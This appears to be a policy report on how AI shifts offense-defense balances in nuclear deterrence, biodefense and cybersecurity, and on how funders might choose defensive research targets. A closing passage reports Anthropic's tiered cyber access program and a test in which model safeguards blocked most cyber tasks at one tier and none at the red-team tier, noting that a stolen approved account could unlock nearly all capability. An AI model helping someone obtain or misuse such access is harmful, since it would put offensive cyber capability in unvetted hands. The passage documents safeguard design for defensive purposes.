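Missile defense against a large attack has been too expensive. Winter-Levy cited a US plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. This agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's doubts about missile defense, though the missiles' advantage is reassuring here because it lets an attacked country retaliate.

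Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop by automating most of the engineering and paperwork. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the spending race, but would win it if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same.

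That example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, while Pimpale suggests that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal, and the rival could add cheap decoys. The example also assumes that AI does not make the rival's missiles any cheaper. But equal prices might be enough for a country that struck first, since it would face far fewer missiles.

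### Whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles

AI could search far more satellite images and sensor data than human analysts can. An article from City St George's, University of London, predicts that by the 2030s sensors may be able to see through the oceans much as radar opened up the skies in the last century.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined technologies expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. Only AI that helps process sound from listening devices made submarines easier to detect. Sanchez calls these gains evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier research underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track because it assumed that their crews would operate them badly. He finds that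 simple countermeasures can protect the missiles today.

An attacker would also have to find every target at the same moment, without a rehearsal. With an independent 95% chance of locating each of ten submarines, it would miss at least one about 40% of the time. Winter-Levy said a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The skeptics' case is weaker if AI progress is very fast. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. A rival's breakthrough could arrive sooner. But some countermeasures, such as decoys, take much less time and do not require advanced AI. Countries would also see a rival building thousands of new sensors or interceptors and could respond, but they might not notice if it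 had better software for analyzing data it already collected.

Such periods of vulnerability have happened before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realized, but never well enough to destroy them all, and the Soviet Union had time to adapt.

Fear of a breakthrough can do harm even if the breakthrough never comes. In 2018, experts convened by RAND warned that AI could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, and that those countries might take drastic steps (Government Executive, 2018). A worried government might build more warheads, move its launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, any of which would make accidents or arms races more likely. This resembles the worst case in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, in which attackers have a moderate advantage,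 so states must arm heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are long and destructive.

### Less time to decide

A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. AI could help warn leaders sooner by combining radar, infrared and intelligence data. Long thinks this would add little risk of false alarms because the current system is already partly automated.

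Faster analysis by AI could help leaders by giving them more time to think, but armed forces may instead use it to act faster. A panelist at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 argued that slow human channels can calm a crisis because they give diplomats time to talk. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgment, even though AI systems can be confidently wrong.

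A few strategists want more automation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a 2019 argument that newer weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated system to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a partly automated one, Perimetr, which could enable a launch if an attack had killed the leadership. Such a system might discourage an enemy from targeting a country's leaders, but an error in it could start a war. The United States and China have rejected letting AI alone decide to use nuclear weapons. Kimball supports this principle but notes that the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or on how to verify compliance.

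### Protective uses

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. They compare each country's records of this material with evidence from seals, samples, camera footage and satellite images. A camera that takes one picture every ten minutes produces more than 52,000 a year, and almost all of them show nothing unusual. AI could pick out the few that need a person's attention. It could also flag new construction in satellite images or discrepancies in a country's records.

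This work favors defenders because the plants that make fissile material are hard to hide. But, as with chemical inspections, AI can't replace inspectors' access to sites. For months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. AI analysis of satellite images could help each side count the other's silos and bombers, either to verify a new treaty or to keep watch without one. The same analysis could help an attacker look for mobile launchers, so a treaty might have to specify what each side may watch. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with uses such as maintenance, sorting images and supporting verification. It also recommends a new review before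 any such tool is used for more dangerous work, because a program that sorts images for inspectors could later be used to choose targets.

Some nuclear research has little to do with weapons. AI can predict when equipment in a power plant will need repair, which makes the plant safer and cheaper to run. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory reported that an AI system had controlled the superheated gas in an experimental magnetic fusion reactor. Research on such reactors could lead to clean power, and materials that withstand heat and radiation could be used in both fission and fusion plants. Fusion research with powerful lasers is closer to weapons work, and the US government funds much of it to help maintain its arsenal without nuclear tests.

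### What analysts have not settled

RAND's April 2026 research agenda came from five workshops with specialists in AI safety and in deterring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In it, Hersman and colleagues set three broad priorities: understanding how AI interacts with these weapons, strengthening the policies and strategic ideas that governments use, and improving how governments assess risks, manage crises and deter attacks. They write that AI's mixed effects complicate traditional thinking about the offense-defense balance, arms races and strategic stability.

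Other groups have found similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* reports that the institute's 2025 workshop revealed a lack of deep analysis of how AI in nuclear command systems would affect deterrence. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* includes hiding versus finding among its four competitions, and describes research on how AI will change war as still at an early stage.

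*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks countries take with AI in nuclear systems depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as on the progress itself. If so, better sensor data would not answer every question. A government that overestimates a rival's AI might put its own forces on higher alert unnecessarily, while one that overestimates its own might trust a system it has never been able to test. Researchers can study these beliefs through interviews and exercises, but the most relevant evidence, such as how well a navy can track submarines, is secret.

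## How to choose research targets that help defenders more

Funders and laboratories have limited money, computing power and staff, so they must choose which problems AI should work on. Those choices affect whether attackers or defenders benefit more, even if nobody can stop AI from speeding up research overall.

### Changing the order of discoveries

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He thought people would eventually develop most important technologies unless science stopped, so influencing their order of arrival is easier than preventing them.

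Suppose a dangerous tool would arrive in six years and a defense against it in nine, leaving people exposed for three years. If AI halves both times, the tool arrives in three years and the defense in four and a half, so the exposure shrinks to 18 months but starts three years earlier. If a funder uses AI only on the defense, the defense arrives 18 months before the tool and there is no exposure.

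Slowing a dangerous technology is usually harder than speeding up a defense, because other countries and companies may keep developing the technology. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain network, argued for defensive acceleration, which aims to make societies safer mainly by developing defenses faster. He also preferred defenses that do not need a central authority to decide who deserves protection, such as clean air, which protects everyone in the room.

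Defensive acceleration mostly helps a laboratory decide what to build. Differential technology development also helps it decide what to avoid or postpone, such as a model that would help attackers before any defense exists.

### Three current programs

OpenAI used the term "defensive acceleration" when it launched a biology program in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, and offers access to some US and allied government teams. The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software to screen DNA orders, and CEPI, the vaccine coalition behind the 100 Days Mission.

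OpenAI's June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, adds early warning, cleaner air and better respiratory protection. OpenAI acknowledges that biodefense also depends on laboratories, factories and health agencies. It promises to measure how much its models could help with misuse and how much they help defenders. The uplift trials so far have measured only help with misuse.

The US Genesis Mission is much larger and has a different purpose. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to double scientific productivity within a decade using AI (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). More than 15 federal agencies now take part (White House, 2026, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*). The Department of Energy, which started the work, selected 297 projects in the first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department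 Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

Most of this research is about neither attack nor defense. The largest of the July awards, $60 million over three years, is for making nuclear power plants faster to build and safer and cheaper to run, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 target problems, nine of them under the heading "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats". These nine include early detection of biological threats and better ways to check what software does, but also faster design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The White House's announcement put the weapons entry under industrial strength instead. So a funder can't tell from a program's label whether a project is defensive.

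RAND's August strategy for reducing the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons has nine measures. According to Axios, they would limit access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. RAND counts public health preparedness as part of deterrence, since an attacker who expects a quick response has less to gain. Only some of the measures need new discoveries, so a funder might do more good by paying for one of the others.

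### Six questions about a research target

The evidence on past weapons programs, AI trials and software repairs suggests six questions to ask before choosing a target. The list is new, and nobody has tested whether it improves a funder's decisions.

1. Can defenders use the result first? A software repair usually passes this test more easily than a vaccine design.
2. Does it cover many threats at once? If a defense works against only one disease, an attacker can choose another.
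3. Who must deploy it, and how fast? A funder should be able to name the organization that would install or distribute the result, and say who would pay. At its January workshop on AI and biology, RAND had participants identify what their proposals depended on and how they might fail.
4. Is the attacker limited by something other than knowledge, such as materials or practical skill? Such limits can change, so research that automates the practical work needs more caution than research that only adds facts.
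5. Would publishing the result help an attacker? If so, the laboratory should decide who may see it before the work starts. In the 2011 bird flu dispute, that argument began only after the experiments were finished.
6. How will rival states read it? Some defenses, such as missile interceptors, can look like preparation for a first strike.

One bad answer can outweigh several good ones, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. If publication would help attackers cause an irreversible catastrophe, it matters little that the work also defends against many threats.

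### Five research lines compared

The answers in this table are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and the organizations named above have not endorsed them.

| Research line | Can defenders use it first? | Does it cover many threats? | Who deploys it, and how fast? | Is the attacker limited by something besides knowledge? | Would publishing help an attacker? | How may rivals read it? |
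|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air cleaning and other broad protection against infection | Yes | Yes | Building owners and employers, over years | Yes | Hardly at all | Reassuring if shared |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Yes | Yes, if it notices unfamiliar diseases | Health agencies, over months or years | Yes | Only details of what it misses | Mostly reassuring |
| Verified software | Yes | Yes, whole categories of flaws | Developers, quickly for new programs and slowly for old devices | Often not | Proofs no, analysis tools possibly | Mostly neutral |
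| Models trained on sensitive biological data | Partly | Sometimes | Drug developers and regulators, over years | Yes for novices, less so for trained groups and states | Possibly, and release is irreversible | Suspicious if secret |
| Wide-area military sensing | Either side can | Yes | Armed forces, quickly if the sensors exist | Often not, since finding targets is the hard part | Partly | Alarming |

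Air cleaning has the most favorable answers, but AI may contribute little to it because the main obstacle is buying and installing the equipment in millions of buildings. A funder could use AI to find cheaper filters or to work out which buildings to equip first, and spend the rest of its money on installation. Cleaner air also reduces ordinary colds and flu, so building owners would benefit even if no attack ever came.

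Early detection is a better target for AI because it means finding faint signals in large amounts of data. The Genesis Mission, OpenAI and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense all recommend it. Early detection also helps against natural outbreaks. However, an alert is useful only if a health agency has staff to investigate it.

Verified software does well on use and coverage. The Genesis list cites expert estimates that good tools for understanding software would make analysts 10 to 100 times as capable but would take decades to build by hand. The Department of Energy hopes AI will cut that to years. Some of these tools would also help attackers work out how someone else's program functions. A cautious funder could publish verified programs and their proofs but give the strongest analysis tools to defenders first.

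Models trained on sensitive biological data are the hardest case because they could speed up both vaccine development and misuse. The practical work required still limits most attackers, but the benefits to defenders also come slowly. A funder could reasonably require restricted access and screening of DNA orders before supporting such a model. A laboratory could also train the model without the sensitive data and measure how much of the medical benefit remains.

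Military sensing can help defenders by warning of an attack, but the same system may help find a rival's hidden nuclear forces. A narrower goal would be safer, such as using AI to detect secret nuclear weapons programs, which supports a rule that most governments accept. The Genesis list includes this goal. Detection should become harder as civilian nuclear power expands and produces more confusing signals.

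A funder still has to decide how many targets to support. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) criticized an earlier list of 26 challenges as too long and advised the Department of Energy to choose a handful with measurable outcomes. The government's list then grew to 33. IFP also recommended concentrating on work where the government adds something that industry does not, and helping discoveries get from the laboratory into use.

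A measurable outcome could be the number of days between the first infections and an alert for outbreak detection, or the share of hospitals or power companies that run verified programs for verified software. Counting papers or discoveries would reward work that AI has already made easier.

Large programs can also take money from other research. IFP reports that most Genesis awards had come out of the Department of Energy's ordinary budget, and warns against giving up small, early projects like those that later made AlphaFold possible. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang.

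### The objection that there are many balances

A 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each pair of opponents has at least two offense-defense balances, because either side might attack, and that a change that improves one balance can make another worse. According to the essay, supporters of defensive acceleration often speak as if a field had only one balance that better defenses could shift.

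The essay's example has two imaginary countries, Countryland and Nationplace. As in Lynn-Jones's ratios, the attacker's cost comes first. Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland would have to spend three times as much to attack it as Nationplace would spend on defense, a ratio of 3:1. Countryland is exposed, and Nationplace has built its army for attack. Nationplace would therefore need to spend only a sixth of what Countryland spends on defense, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives the compound balance:

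3/1 × 1/6 = 3/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 favors attack. Countryland must spend 3 on attack for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defense, but 6 on defense for every 1 that Nationplace spends on attack. Defending is twice as expensive as attacking for Countryland, and Nationplace's advantage is twice as large in attack as in defense. So each country has some reason to attack first, even though the balance strongly favors defense when Countryland attacks.

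Now suppose that Countryland builds fortifications that raise the second ratio from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3:1, which favors defense. But a third country, Stateground, secretly has biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The fortifications would remove that fear by keeping the disease inside Countryland.

If the balance between Countryland and Stateground then becomes 1:50, the geometric mean of the two compound balances is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4. The defenses have made the whole system more favorable to attack. According to the essay, how to combine balances is an open question, and a different method could give a different answer.

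The author concludes that peace depends more on diplomacy and alliances than on inventions, and that people worried about catastrophic risks focus too much on defensive technology and too little on political institutions. This warning is fair for projects such as missile defense and military sensing. The compound balance measures incentives and doesn't predict war. It matters only if a country can protect itself by attacking first, which is difficult when the other side can retaliate with hidden nuclear weapons.

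The objection is much weaker when the danger comes from individuals. The essay's author accepts that the defender's role is clear against a lone bioterrorist. Such a person has no territory to defend and no army for a government to fear, so there is no second balance to multiply by the first. Better detection or cleaner air makes the attack less effective without giving anyone a new reason to strike. The case is less clear for well-funded terrorist groups, because governments may attack them first.

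Stateground's change of mind also depended on a defense that confined the disease to the country under attack. Cleaner air and early warning would reduce the number of victims in any country that used them, including the one attacked. A funder that shares such defenses internationally therefore gives rivals less reason to be suspicious than one that keeps them for a single country.

### Giving defenders a head start

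Structured access is an option for research that is worth pursuing but too dangerous to release to everyone. It means giving powerful tools or data to vetted users first, or in tiers. Anthropic has done this for cybersecurity since it began Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that safeguards are hard to make both strong and precise because attackers and defenders use the same skills.

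In October 2026, Anthropic replaced a single level of access for security professionals with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Main users | Work it allows | Approved users per organization | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security staff, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious programs, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
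| Red Team Access | Teams that attack systems with permission to test them | Authorized test attacks and the tools for them | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids | Authorized test attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 | None, since Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

Programmers can review their own code and fix known flaws without joining the program. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and some other uses, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

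The Hacker News reports that Anthropic compared its access tiers by giving its Claude Opus 5.5 model 50 cybersecurity tasks. Without access to the program, the model's safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

At the Red Team level, the safeguards therefore did not limit the model on these tasks, so safety depends on choosing the right people and protecting their accounts. Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, and it normally records what users do. Someone who stole an approved account could still use nearly all of the model's capabilities until the theft was noticed.

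Vetting also favors established organizations. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. A clinic with no security staff would have to hire a firm that has separate approval to serve customers. The least protected organizations, which are among the easiest to attack, may therefore benefit last.

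A head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model from another company or one they can run on their own computers. If that takes a year, an organization that installs patches within three months has time to protect its systems, but one that needs ten years to replace its equipment does not.

Biology has fewer defenses that people can deploy within a year. One is screening software for DNA suppliers, so Fourth Eon is a sensible early partner for OpenAI.

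Some researchers want tiered access to biological data as well as to models. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's August strategy, told Axios that drug companies already keep much of their data private, and that she worries more about openly available tools and data from universities. She wants large public projects that produce data for curing diseases, with access to the most dangerous data sets limited to legitimate scientists. Other proposals would restrict only a narrow set of new data about viruses.

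Such limits make it harder for outside scientists to check results, and researchers in poorer countries may struggle to prove that they are legitimate in order to get access. During an outbreak, the limits could also delay the sharing that defenders need most. Nobody can recall data that is already public, so restrictions would work best for data that scientists have not yet collected.

Tiered access also gives companies and committees the power to decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of central authority Buterin hoped to avoid. Funders can limit that power by publishing the criteria, letting rejected applicants appeal to someone independent, and agreeing in advance on when data will become open. They can also set deadlines for access decisions, since a committee that took months to decide who could use biological data could use up much of the head start it was supposed to protect.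 Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days.
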